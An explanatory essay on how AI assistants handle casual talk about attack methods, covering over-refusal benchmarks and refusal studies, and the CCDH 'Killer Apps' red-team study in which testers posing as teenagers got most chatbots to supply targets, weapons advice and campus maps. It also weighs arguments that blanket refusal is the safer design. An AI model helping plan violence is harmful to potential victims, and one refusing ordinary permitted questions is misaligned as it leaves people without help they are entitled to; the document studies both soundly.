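# How an AI assistant should respond to casual speculation about attack methods

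## What casual speculation about attacks is, and what an assistant can do with it

Casual speculation about attack methods is talk about how an attack could work, from someone who mentions no target, plan or wish to carry it out. People do it after films, in online forums, over dinner, and now with AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Most are curious, and some are angry, joking or writing a story. Very rarely, one is preparing to hurt people. An assistant has little besides the text to go on, and the company that builds it has to decide in advance how it should respond.

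Suppose a user has just watched a thriller in which saboteurs black out a city. The user asks an assistant why nobody simply attacks the power grid in real life, and how that would even work. From there the conversation could go in several directions:

- The user stays curious, and wants to know how engineers restart a network after a blackout and whether the film got anything right.
- The user moves on to a bad week at work and writes, in violent words, about what ought to happen to their employer.
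- The user names a particular installation and a date.
- The user writes nothing alarming, but comes back to the subject the next night, and every night for weeks.

All four users send the same opening message, word for word, so any rule for responding to it applies to all of them. Anyone judging such a rule has to weigh its effect on everybody who might send the message.

Later messages can help an assistant judge a user's intent, but some are clearer than others. A named installation and a date are hard to misread. Violent words about an employer sound worse than the opening question but may only reflect a bad week. The fourth user, who returns every night, never writes an alarming sentence, so only a system that retains information between conversations could notice the pattern. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists fictional, historical, political and personal reasons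 for raising violence, and it also notes that messages can look harmless individually but less so together. The company has since tried giving its models summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier chats. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations*, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others on the model GPT-5.5 Instant, and users showed no meaningful preference either way in everyday chats. However, everyday chats are an easier test than innocent conversations that resemble dangerous ones, such as those of a disaster-film fan who asks about blackouts every night and would look much like the fourth user.

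### Speculation, venting, fiction, threats and planning

Several other kinds of talk resemble speculation. Venting is expressing anger or distress, sometimes in violent words, without intending to act. Fiction places the violence in an invented story, script or game. A threat is a statement that the speaker will or may harm someone, and planning is working out the practical steps of an attack one means to carry out. The curious user appears to be speculating, the angry one venting, and the one with a date in mind threatening or planning. The nightly visitor is harder to classify because each message is speculation, but the repetition could be a hobby or fixation, a growing preoccupation with a person, grievance or past attack that crowds out the rest of life.

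Intent is a settled aim to do harm, as distinct from a thought, a fantasy or a passing wish. The wording of a message is only a rough guide to it. Venting and planning are both defined partly by intent, so nobody can apply either label from the words alone. People make threats they would never carry out, and a person with a real plan may make none. OpenAI's rules on contacting the police are flexible because a user may pose an imminent danger without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and suspect a novelist who discusses all three at length because the plot needs them.

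### Responses in the chat, and steps the company takes afterwards

Public argument about chatbots and violence often treats the choice as one between answering and refusing. An assistant that receives the power-grid question has more room than that. It can:

- answer fully, as it would a question about how bridges fail;
- answer in general terms, explaining that operators design networks to withstand the loss of single parts and that repair crews restore supply, without discussing any real network's weak points;
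- ask a question, for instance whether a film or a piece of writing prompted this;
- respond to the person's state, which for the angry user would mean taking up the week at work before the grid, or instead of it;
- decline one part of the request and answer the rest;
- decline everything;
- end the chat.

An assistant can combine many of these responses. For example, it could naturally reply to the opening message with a general answer followed by a question about the film. Answering in general terms and declining one part can produce nearly the same text, except that when the assistant declines, it tells the user it is leaving something out.

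Ending the chat is the newest of these options at OpenAI. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If that happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account.

Pausing an account is one of the steps that a company, rather than the assistant, may take after the conversation, based on more evidence and with higher stakes for the user. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, or the company may ban the user, who can appeal. A small number of cases are investigated further, and the company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI made more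 than 200 of these reports, called referrals, in the third quarter of 2026, Constantin noted.

Keeping the two levels apart matters when judging a reply, because a gentle answer does not commit the company to doing nothing. The user who named a date might receive a brief refusal from the assistant and later a visit from the police. The angry user might receive sympathy in the chat and never learn that a reviewer had looked at the exchange and closed the case.

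### Two invitations to speculate in public

Open speculation about attacks was common well before chatbots. In April 2006 the American security technologist Bruce Schneier announced a Movie-Plot Threat Contest on his blog, asking readers for the most unlikely terrorist attack scenarios that were still plausible and offering a signed copy of one of his books as the prize (Schneier, 2006). He described the purpose as "absurd humor" that he hoped would also make the point that security measures do not make people safer if they depend on guessing correctly what terrorists will do next. Adweek linked the contest to a 2005 essay in which he had argued that money spent defending one kind of target is wasted when the attackers choose another. Techdirt's *Homeland Security To Discuss Terrorist Scenarios With Sci-Fi Writers* (2007) drew the same lesson, arguing that with thousands of scenarios to consider,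 preparing for any individual one begins to look silly.

By the end of the month the post had 782 comments. In *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, Schneier (2006) sorted the entries into broad categories, one of which was basic infrastructure, including the electricity supply. People had therefore already discussed the thriller viewer's question in public for fun. Some readers emailed Schneier ideas they thought too frightening to post, and others wrote to accuse him of helping terrorists. He thought both groups wrongly assumed that attacks are easy and that terrorists lack only good ideas. "Anyone can figure out how to cause terror," he replied. "The hard part is execution." Willing recruits are scarce, coordination is difficult and mistakes are easy to make.

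If attack ideas are easy to come up with but hard to carry out, a list of them adds little to anyone's ability to do harm. That is a good defence of a comment thread, but it is weaker for an assistant, which can answer one follow-up question after another as a page of blog comments cannot. Help with execution could add a good deal to someone's ability to do harm.

Sixteen months later the economist Steven Levitt, co-author of *Freakonomics*, tried much the same thing in front of a larger audience. On the first day that the New York Times hosted his blog, he asked readers how they would attack if they were terrorists, and sketched a scenario of his own. According to TechNewsWorld's *NYT Blogger Brings Open Source Mindset to War on Terror*, Levitt presumed that far more opponents of terrorism than terrorists read the blog, so airing ideas would be a "public service" that gave defenders a chance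 to prepare. By early the next afternoon the post had just under 600 comments. Many were earnest suggestions, but others attacked the exercise. One reader granted that plenty of information was already available but still called it extremely irresponsible to suggest more. CBS News' *Competitive Research* was more favorable, and compared the post to a business studying a rival to predict its next moves.

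Critics outside the comment thread objected on different grounds. Gabriel Schoenfeld, whom the blog post *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007) quotes at length, disliked the "glib and flippant tone" of Levitt's post and thought the danger was real. His example was Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit who struggled at flight school in Minnesota and might have needed only slight prompting to find an easier way to kill. The blogger who quoted him separately complained that Levitt knew too little about terrorism to contribute anything, whereas serious scenario analysis can reveal weaknesses that officials then correct. Ingram (2007), in *Freakonomics gives trolling lessons*, treated Levitt's post as a way to get traffic and comments. Schneier (2007), in *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest*, found the accusations of helping terrorists far more interesting than the suggested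 attacks, because he had faced the same accusations.

Levitt returned to the subject in Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II* after his first post brought him more hate mail than anything since his work on abortion and crime. The writers could not decide whether he was "a moron, a traitor, or both". He answered that terrorists presumably spend their time thinking up plots and that the supply of simple ones is practically endless. Six years had passed without a major attack in the United States, which suggested to him that the terrorists were incompetent or that terror was not really their goal. He allowed that prevention might have played some part, but he guessed that the threat was just not that great.

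Levitt and Schoenfeld were to some extent talking about different people. Levitt had in mind plotters who have already thought of the obvious attacks, and Schoenfeld a floundering one who has not. Both could be right, since most plotters might learn nothing from such a post while an occasional one would. Neither offered an actual example. When TechNewsWorld asked Herbert Strauss, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, whether the blog could seed an attack, he said "Sure," and added, "but so could a novel." He described the risk more narrowly, saying that an exchange of ideas becomes dangerous if someone reveals a vulnerability that is not yet widely known and terrorists learn of it before the government can act.

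Governments have also speculated about attacks. Techdirt reported in May 2007 that the US Department of Homeland Security was consulting science-fiction writers about terrorist scenarios. An earlier official project, a futures market for predicting political and terrorist events, ended in 2003 after the Senate intervened.

The two posts together drew more than 1,300 comments within weeks, though a fair number of Levitt's were complaints. Interest in how an attack might work is therefore weak evidence that someone wants to carry one out. The comparison with chatbots is limited, however, because Schneier and Levitt invited the speculation and gave it a harmless purpose, and anyone could read the comments and object. A person writing to an assistant has usually stated no purpose, and nobody else is there to object.

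### Where opinions divide

There are broadly four views of how an assistant should respond. The first is that it should answer freely, much as a library would, because nearly everyone who asks is harmless and the information is usually easy to find. The second is that it should refuse once the conversation turns to violence, because a wrong answer could get people killed and a refusal does little harm. The third is that it should discuss the subject in general terms with anyone but withhold working detail, such as quantities, steps, suppliers or a target's weak points. The fourth is that it should decide how much to say based on signs of anger, distress or intent in the person asking.

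OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published principles for how its models should behave, includes a red line against using them to facilitate acts of violence. Supporters of all four views could accept that rule, and they would agree that the user who has named an installation and a date should get no help. They disagree about what counts as facilitating and how to respond to the other three users.

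Much of the disagreement is about whether intent shows in text. If it does, an assistant can be open with the curious and careful with the few whose messages seem worrying. If it does not, the assistant needs a rule that works without knowing who is asking, and that rule will treat the film-goer and the saboteur alike. People also disagree about uplift, the usual term for the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an answer, beyond what they could easily get elsewhere. Levitt thought the uplift from his post was close to zero, while Schoenfeld thought a hint might be enough for the wrong reader.

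Over-refusal, which means declining or heavily restricting a harmless request, leaves the film-goer without an explanation of how blackouts work. It may also cut off the angry employee when a calm reply would have helped. If these losses are trivial, refusing at the first mention of an attack is a reasonable precaution even against a very rare danger. If they are significant, the total loss grows with every harmless person who asks, while the benefit depends on the few who are dangerous and on whether a refusal would actually hinder them.

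## The case for answering freely, and what refusals cost

Supporters of answering freely point out that most askers are harmless, and that textbooks and official reports on past blackouts already explain how power grids fail and recover. They also argue, as a matter of principle, that people should be free to think and talk about terrible things without first proving that they mean no harm.

There is good evidence that violent talk is a poor sign of violent intent. The evidence that refusals do real harm is more limited, and some of it supports giving a careful partial answer rather than a full one.

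### How common violent thoughts are

Many people admit to darker thoughts than wondering how a blackout works. In two studies published in 1993, Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets asked American undergraduates whether they had ever imagined killing someone. In the first study 68% said yes, and in the second 69%, according to Boyson (2006), in *The Relationship Between a Predisposition to Think About Killing and Media Violence*. The most common trigger was feeling personally threatened. Boyson also describes a 2000 study by Crabb, in which 45% of 295 participants recalled a recent fantasy about killing someone. Among those who had imagined using a weapon, 84% said the fantasy was modeled on something, most often a film.

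The psychologist David Buss later led a much larger study of 5,000 people, described in UT Austin's *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes* (2005). Only 375 participants (7.5%) had committed murder, so the very high rates Buss found mostly describe people who had never killed anyone.

Researchers on a Swiss project followed 1,465 young people from schools across Zurich and asked about violent thoughts in the previous 30 days only. At 17, close to one in five had imagined killing someone they knew, the University of Cambridge reported.

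| Study | Who answered | Fantasy | Men or boys | Women or girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenrick and Sheets, first study | US undergraduates | Killing someone, ever | 73% | 66% |
| Kenrick and Sheets, second study | US undergraduates | Killing someone, ever | 79% | 58% |
| Buss | 5,000 people, including 375 murderers | Killing someone, ever | 91% | 84% |
| Zurich, age 17 | Young people from city schools | Killing someone they know, past 30 days | 25% | 13% |
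| Zurich, age 20 | The same group, three years on | Killing someone they know, past 30 days | 14% | 5.5% |

The Zurich study also helps explain the angry employee. Among 17-year-old boys who had not been mistreated in the past year, the probability of having a violent fantasy in the past month was 56%. It was 85% for boys who reported five kinds of mistreatment, such as taunts, beatings or harassment, and 97% for those who reported ten. For girls, the probability rose from 23% with no mistreatment to 73% with ten kinds. Money troubles and parents' separation had no significant effect. Manuel Eisner, the criminologist who led the work, concluded that being harmed by other people makes someone vengeful in a way that general hardship does not. A user who writes violently about a manager may well have been mistreated.

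Violent thoughts also fade for most people. In *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025) followed the Zurich group to age 24 and found that these thoughts declined strongly from late adolescence, though people who had more of them at 17 still tended to have more later.

Violent thoughts can still matter. According to the Cambridge announcement, the earlier Zurich study did not examine whether the fantasies led to violence. Eisner and colleagues cite other research in which mentally rehearsing aggression predicted violent behaviour among ordinary people, psychiatric inpatients and convicted offenders. They add that persistent preoccupation with grievance and killing is common among convicted murderers, terrorists and school shooters. However, if something is common among both murderers and everyone else, noticing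 it in a stranger is weak evidence that the person is dangerous. Persistent preoccupation may be more informative than a single thought.

The surveys may also be a poor guide to chatbot users. They counted people who admitted to a violent thought on a questionnaire, and people who choose to type one to an assistant may be more troubled, or just more talkative. Even so, the thriller viewer has no victim in mind and no grievance, so the question is milder than anything the surveys covered.

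### *United States v. Valle*

American judges have had to decide how much violent talk proves about the person talking. *United States v. Valle* (2015), a Second Circuit case, concerned Gilberto Valle, a New York City police officer who spent his nights on a fetish website, sharing photographs of women he knew, including his wife, and discussing kidnapping and killing them. His wife found the messages and went to the federal authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap, but the trial judge, Paul Gardephe, threw out the verdict for lack of evidence, and the appeals court upheld his decision by two votes to one.

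Valle had chatted with 24 people on the site. Eight to ten agents and about two prosecutors helped sort the conversations. They classed 21 of the 24 as sharing a fantasy and three as planning real crimes. The lead agent explained that the "real" chats contained names, dates and the kind of activity a real crime would involve, and that people in the other chats had said they were fantasizing.

The judges compared the supposedly real chats with the "fantasy" ones and could find no material difference. Both included photographs of real women, dates for kidnappings, haggling over prices, claims to have watched the victims, and references to equipment that did not exist. In many of the "fantasy" chats, nobody mentioned that they were fantasy. One evening Valle discussed kidnapping a woman in a supposedly real chat, and an hour later discussed kidnapping the same woman in a supposedly imaginary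 one.

A named target and a date are good reason for an assistant to withhold help, but they are weaker proof of what the person means to do. Both appeared in conversations that the prosecution itself regarded as make-believe.

The majority gave more weight to what did or didn't happen outside the chats. Valle never learned his partners' real names, phoned them or met them. He withheld one supposed victim's address when a partner asked. Planned kidnapping dates passed without anyone mentioning them, and he had agreed to three kidnappings on the same day in places thousands of miles apart. The court accepted his web searches on how to kidnap and restrain people as relevant to intent but not as proof of it. He also had lunch with one of the women, but his wife and baby were there, and the visit was consistent with an existing friendship.

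Two clinicians, Frederick Berlin and Chris Kraft, had submitted a brief supporting Valle. In the copy posted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, they argue that the internet makes taboo fantasies more visible but "no more indicative of criminality" (EFF (2015)). The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Thoughts that people once kept to themselves now leave a written record, and a company that reads it may mistake this visibility for a rise in danger.

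The same court reached the opposite result four years later, in a ruling that FindLaw publishes as *United States v. Asch*. Robert Asch also said he had only been fantasizing, but he had spoken to his partners by phone, used his real name, and crossed state lines to meet one of them and look at places to leave a body. In a second plot, he bought equipment and watched the intended victim, who was an undercover agent. The court upheld his convictions. Michael Van Hise, one of the men the jury found he had conspired with, was also one of the three "real" partners in Valle's case. Van Hise's meetings and calls with Asch were enough to prove a conspiracy, although his chats with Valle had not been.

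Chester Straub, the dissenting judge in *Valle*, thought his colleagues were wrong to examine the evidence piece by piece, because the jury had heard all of it together and rejected the fantasy defence. His complaint could also apply to judging a long conversation one message at a time, since messages that look harmless individually may be concerning when read together.

The criminal case does not create any right to an answer from a chatbot. The majority asked whether a jury could be sure beyond reasonable doubt because a man's liberty was at stake, whereas nobody goes to prison when an assistant declines a question. The majority also said that such fantasies can do social harm. The case is more useful as a lesson about evidence, because a team of investigators with thousands of messages, a browsing history and witnesses who knew the man could not point to a feature of the text that separated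 planning from play. The court did note that none of the investigators appeared to have special training in telling the two apart. An assistant usually has far less evidence than they had.

This only partly supports answering freely. If violent talk does not prove intent, an assistant has no good reason to treat the film-goer as a suspect, but by the same reasoning it cannot tell from the text that a particular user is harmless. Supporters therefore have to argue that few users are dangerous and that a general answer gives them little help.

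### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with safe prompts that sound dangerous. They send each prompt to a model, label the reply as an answer, a partial refusal or a full refusal, and report the share refused. Paul Röttger and colleagues published an early test of this kind, XSTest, in 2023. It has 250 safe prompts, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a running process. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. With its standard instructions, Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused about another 22%.

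Writing prompts by hand limits the size of a test, so for OR-Bench, in 2024, Cui and colleagues used language models to generate 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They picked out roughly 1,000 that leading models were especially likely to refuse, and added 600 harmful prompts as a check. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts generally rejected more of the harmless ones too, so much of what looked like caution at that time was a reaction to alarming words.

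Developers have since trained their models to refuse fewer harmless requests, so those early scores are a poor guide to current assistants. In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both refused fewer than one in 200 of the harmless requests in its test. That is far lower than Llama 2's rate, although the two tests used different prompts and XSTest was built to provoke mistakes. A low average can also hide frequent refusals on particular subjects. If only a few of a test's questions are about violence, a model could refuse a good share of them and still score well overall.

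Some models have continued to refuse messages from people in distress. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These posts don't ask for dangerous information, so there is little reason to refuse them. Phi-4-mini, a small model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection they came from. The range was 9.5% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3% to 7% for GPT-4o-mini, and the other five models were mostly close to zero. Most of the models were small, and several were old by late 2026, so the higher figures may not be typical of the assistants most people use.

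The rest of that study indicates that fewer refusals would not be enough for these users, because how the assistant engaged also mattered a good deal. Goel and colleagues checked the replies for 29 specific faults, such as ignoring what the person had said or affirming a harmful belief. On the largest collection, between 18% and 64% of replies had at least one, and even models that hardly ever refused gave faulty replies. When the researchers told the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, the models engaged more often, but their replies did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Instructions written with clinicians reduced both the refusals and the faults.

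### How refusals are worded, and how people take them

Some of the harm may come from the wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified the 3,200 replies by what reason the model gave and how it put it. Since the prompts were harmful, the results give no rate of over-refusal. They do show what a person is likely to read when a model refuses:

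- Seventy per cent of refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm or illegality of the request. Only 6% pointed to the company's rules, and 23% gave no reason.
- Ninety per cent were explicit, and none of the models softened a refusal by sounding unsure.
- Apologies had nearly vanished. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, and those from early 2026 in 4% or fewer.
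- Thirty-nine per cent went on to provide some safer information or help in the same reply.

Refusing on moral grounds is fair when somebody has asked for help with a crime. It is insulting to a person who has asked how a film plot would work, because it treats the question as an admission of criminal intent. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in some replies that sounded kind, in which a few models responded to violent requests by suggesting that the user might be struggling with urges to hurt people and should see a professional. A novelist might find that more offensive than a plain refusal. However, the study analysed only the text of the replies and did not measure how readers felt about them.

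Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. In the interviews, people described shame, anger and a feeling of abandonment. One man had wanted help during an online quarrel and felt "kind of betrayed" when the chatbot declined, although he knew he was dealing with a machine and its safety rules. Another mentioned that alcohol tired him more as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He then wondered who might be using what he had written.

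The survey ratings were much milder than the interviews. Participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Participants also rated the long-term effects more favourably than the immediate ones. The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these sources lean towards bad experiences, which if anything should have lowered the ratings. One user who had been angry at the time later decided that the chatbot had been right to send him to a crisis centre. Several professionals preferred a referral to a person over an unpredictable reply from a machine, even if the user felt rejected. The study is small and concerns mental health support, so it is evidence of how a refusal can affect someone, but not of how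 often those effects occur.

In a larger experiment, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of queries and responses. The responses ranged from flat refusals to partial answers, which gave general information but left out anything the user could act on. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the user's actual motive made almost no difference. The experiment measured opinions of single exchanges, so it cannot show whether a partial answer keeps an angry person talking or sends a curious one away satisfied. The result also supports withholding working detail as much as it supports answering freely, because much of the resentment disappeared even though the assistant left that detail out.

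Partial answers seem to be rare. Models met part of a harmful request in only 4% of the replies that Li and colleagues classified, though this figure excludes refusals that came with safer information.

### Who bears the cost

A refusal is a small annoyance for the thriller viewer, who can use a search engine instead, but it is a much bigger problem for people who return to the subject because of their work or something that has happened to them.

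A novelist writing about a saboteur may have a hundred questions, and an assistant that refuses one in ten is of little use for the book. Someone who guards a hospital or plans security for a festival has to think about attacks as part of the job, and often cannot prove to a chatbot that they do this work. A student who asks why a historical plot failed may get a lecture on ethics and conclude that the subject is improper. People with an established employer can sometimes get special access or use professional tools, so refusals affect amateurs, freelancers and young people more.

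People who ask out of fear are easy to overlook. After an attack in the news, someone might ask how it could happen and whether it could happen on their own train. They want to hear about safeguards and how unlikely an attack is. A refusal withholds that reassurance and can suggest that the danger is too serious to talk about.

Refusals may harm angry people most. In the Zurich figures, violent fantasies become more likely as mistreatment increases, so a violent sentence can be the first thing somebody says about being bullied. A professional interviewed by Tang and colleagues warned that a person who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that even the AI did not want to help. If that person then ends the conversation, nobody has asked what happened to them. It is hard to know how many people react this way, because those who leave do not report back.

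Other users switch services after a refusal, as one of the interviewed users did in moving from ChatGPT to Google's Gemini. A would-be attacker can do the same, which reduces any safety the refusal provided. The company that refused can also no longer see the conversation, and if the next service has weaker safeguards, everyone is worse off.

### Whether an assistant is like a library

Opponents say the comparison with a library leaves out most of what makes an assistant different. Unlike a book, an assistant adapts to its user, in a private conversation that can go on all night with nobody there to object, as people did on Levitt's blog. Training also tends to make assistants warm and agreeable. Someone brooding on revenge could go over the same scene again and again with an assistant that keeps supplying material and never expresses concern.

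There is some evidence for this concern. The research on mental rehearsal that Eisner and colleagues cite suggests that going over violence repeatedly is worse than having a passing thought about it. People also become attached to chatbots. One user told Tang and colleagues that he had been furious at a refusal because a friend is "supposed to talk to me about everything". A person who feels that way may give a chatbot's approval more weight than anything he reads in a library book. Valle had human partners who encouraged him and added details, and he is not known to have acted on any of it, but one case cannot show how others would respond to similar encouragement.

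Supporters of open answers can reply that the danger here comes from flattery and repetition, and that refusing to explain blackouts prevents neither. An assistant can describe how engineers restore a power network without showing enthusiasm for wrecking one. It can disagree with a user who wants revenge, or ask why the subject keeps coming up, as a clinician would. OpenAI's systems also flag some chats for staff to read, so the conversation is less private than it seems. A refusal may send the user to a website where other members join in the speculation, rather than to a sensible friend.

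This reply is convincing for the thriller viewer's first question, and probably for the angry employee as well. It works less well for the user who returns every night. Each of that user's questions deserves an answer on its own, but any harm would come from the accumulation, which a rule of answering freely does not address. Supporters can add that the assistant should watch for repetition and change its manner, but that means judging the person, which the library model was supposed to avoid. The reply also covers only general facts. It does not justify giving out quantities, steps or a real site's weak points, and an assistant that gathers scattered public details and explains how they fit together may help an attacker in ways that no single library book would.

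## The case for refusing when talk turns to violence

An assistant that explains blackouts to someone watching a thriller will give the same explanation to the rare user who wants to cause one. People who favour refusing would write the rule with that user in mind, so they want the assistant to stop helping once a conversation turns to attacking people or services that people depend on. They accept that nearly everyone it turns away will have meant no harm.

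### Why refuse before intent is clear

Harmless users can usually recover from a refusal. Someone curious about a thriller they watched can rephrase the question, search the web or complain to the company, but nobody can bring back the victims of an attack. Supporters of refusing conclude that a company should refuse when it can't tell whether a user is harmless.

They also worry about speed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported a warning from the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies harm online, that a chatbot user can get from a vague impulse to a plan within minutes. OpenAI began its April 2026 statement on community safety with a similar thought about "how quickly violent intent can move from words to action". Someone in a rage normally needs time to find information, and in that time may calm down or say something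 that alarms a friend. An assistant that answers one follow-up after another shortens that time. A refusal might therefore help even when the information is on the open web, because looking for it takes time. This account is plausible, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

An assistant cannot check a user's story. A user who claims to be writing a novel may well be writing one, but a would-be attacker can make the same claim, so anyone who knows about an exception for novelists can use it. Refusing early also means the assistant does not have to notice when a long conversation becomes dangerous, which is an advantage with a user who returns every night.

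The trade-off can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that a share *p* of the people asking a question are dangerous, that an answer raises a dangerous person's chance of carrying out an attack by *d*, that the attack would do harm *H*, and that a refusal costs each harmless person *c*. Refusing does more good than harm when:

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the result is to how much an answer helps an attacker. Suppose one asker in a million is dangerous and an answer raises that person's chance of success by one in a hundred. Refusing 100 million people then prevents one attack. An attack that kills ten people, each with 40 years left to live, destroys 400 years of life. If each refusal wastes a minute, 100 million of them waste about 190 years, so refusing is better. If the answer raises the chance by only one in a thousand, preventing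 one attack takes a billion refusals, which waste about 1,900 years, so answering is better. Many people would reject adding up wasted minutes and comparing them with deaths. Even so, although the irreversibility of death makes *H* very large, a small enough *d* can outweigh it.

### The *Killer Apps* study

In March 2026, people who favor refusal gained some evidence that chatbots were helping users they should have turned away. CCDH and CNN's investigative unit had posed as users planning violent attacks and questioned ten chatbots, and CCDH published the results as *Killer Apps*. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers used 18 scenarios and posed as 13-year-old boys. The scenarios were set in the United States and the European Union and covered school shootings and stabbings, assassinations of politicians, and bombings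 of political parties and synagogues.

The researchers gave the chatbots several warning signs before asking for anything practical. The Verge Today's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* describes supposed teenagers who first showed clear mental distress, then asked about past acts of violence, and only then asked about targets and weapons. ASIS International adds that the prompts contained racist cues, antisemitic ideas, references to political divisions, and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them.

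The researchers counted advice on locations or weapons as help and scored discouragement separately. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, a reply counted as discouragement only if it recognized the violent intent and warned the user about safety, morality or the law. Engadget reported that 75% of replies across all ten chatbots gave help and 12% offered discouragement. The results for individual chatbots below come from the report's key findings, reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*.

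| Chatbot | Help or refusal | Discouragement |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of replies | Not reliable |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% | Not reliable |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Helped in more than half | Occasional |
| Gemini, Copilot and Replika | Helped in more than half | Not reliable |
| Character.AI | Helped in more than half | Not reliable; encouraged violence in seven cases |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% | Not reliable |
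| Claude | Refused in 68% | In 76% of replies |

Most of the discouragement came from Claude. Assuming every chatbot gave the same number of replies, the other nine discouraged users about 5% of the time on average. Claude discouraged users more often than it refused, so at least some of its replies discouraged them without refusing.

The sample was small. Claude's figure comes from 49 refusals in 72 cases, according to Gizmodo, which thought the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour but "eyebrow-raising at the very least". With 72 replies each, the margin of error puts Claude's true refusal rate between about 57% and 79%, and My AI's between about 43% and 66%. These ranges overlap, so Claude may have ranked above My AI by chance, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is far too wide to be explained that way.

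Some individual replies are harder to excuse than the percentages. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. DeepSeek ended its advice on choosing a rifle by wishing the user happy and safe shooting. Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" but then gave detailed advice on rifles. Character.AI, on which users talk to invented characters, suggested physically assaulting a politician the user disliked. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* reports that Deniz Demir, Character.AI's head of safety engineering, told CNN that a new service for under-18s does not allow open-ended conversations.

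### Warning signs and idle speculation

Every user in *Killer Apps* gave the chatbot reasons to suspect violent intent. The study therefore measures how chatbots respond to warning signs, and it offers little evidence about the thriller viewer, who gives none. Supporters of all four views would want an assistant to withhold practical help from a distressed boy who moves from discussing past attacks to discussing targets and weapons. A chatbot could have done well in this test by discussing violence freely in general terms but withholding practical details, or by becoming more careful as the warning signs accumulated.

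The key findings include no results for innocent users who asked similar questions, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score for refusals. If it added the same stern warning to every refusal, it could also score very well on discouragement, even though it would be wrongly accusing novelists and history students of planning murders. Testers can detect such a chatbot with matched pairs of conversations that ask the same thing but differ in one sign of intent.

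CCDH's researchers did not need to include innocent users, because they wanted to know whether would-be attackers could get help. A chatbot that gives campus maps to a boy interested in school violence has failed, however well it treats everyone else. CCDH's summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, also cites the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, as a sign that such conversations are sometimes followed by real violence.

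CCDH goes further and argues that "the guardrails exist" and that most companies choose not to use them. Claude's results support the first claim, but a company might have a good reason not to adopt a safeguard that also turned away many harmless users. Claude refused very few harmless requests in Anthropic's May 2025 test, which suggests that it was not simply refusing everything in CCDH's test. However, Anthropic's test used different prompts and possibly different models.

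Copilot's remark about being careful may be the most useful result for supporters of refusing. If an assistant can express caution and still give the advice, a rule that relies on noticing signs of intent seems unreliable, and a rule based only on the subject seems safer. Claude's results are evidence against this view, because Claude recognized and challenged the intent in about three-quarters of its replies. The study is therefore better evidence that most companies could respond more consistently to obvious warning signs than that assistants should refuse everyone who mentions an attack.

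The figures are also getting old. The researchers tested the chatbots in late 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released several newer models since. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study, so it would be unfair to use its percentages to describe chatbots in December 2026.

### OpenAI's rules of 30 October 2026

OpenAI has since moved partway towards refusing requests based on their subject. On 30 October 2026 it announced new limits on what ChatGPT will tell people about violence, some for all users and some only for teenagers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes them in detail.

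OpenAI's rule on past mass attacks comes closest to a refusal based on subject. ChatGPT should give less detail about these attacks and the attackers, even when the detail is elsewhere online. It should not reconstruct an attack, describe the weapons and equipment or how the attacker obtained them, or closely compare the harm that different attacks caused. Constantin reported that OpenAI applies this rule "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected the victims and their community, and how to recognize warning signs.

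Since the rule covers facts that anyone can look up, secrecy cannot be its main purpose. The comparisons could add to attackers' notoriety, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI：ChatGPT可自动终止表现出暴力执念的对话* (2026), a Chinese account of the announcement. Someone who wants to be remembered might try to climb a ranking by number of victims. A full reconstruction also gathers scattered facts into a single account that is easier to imitate.

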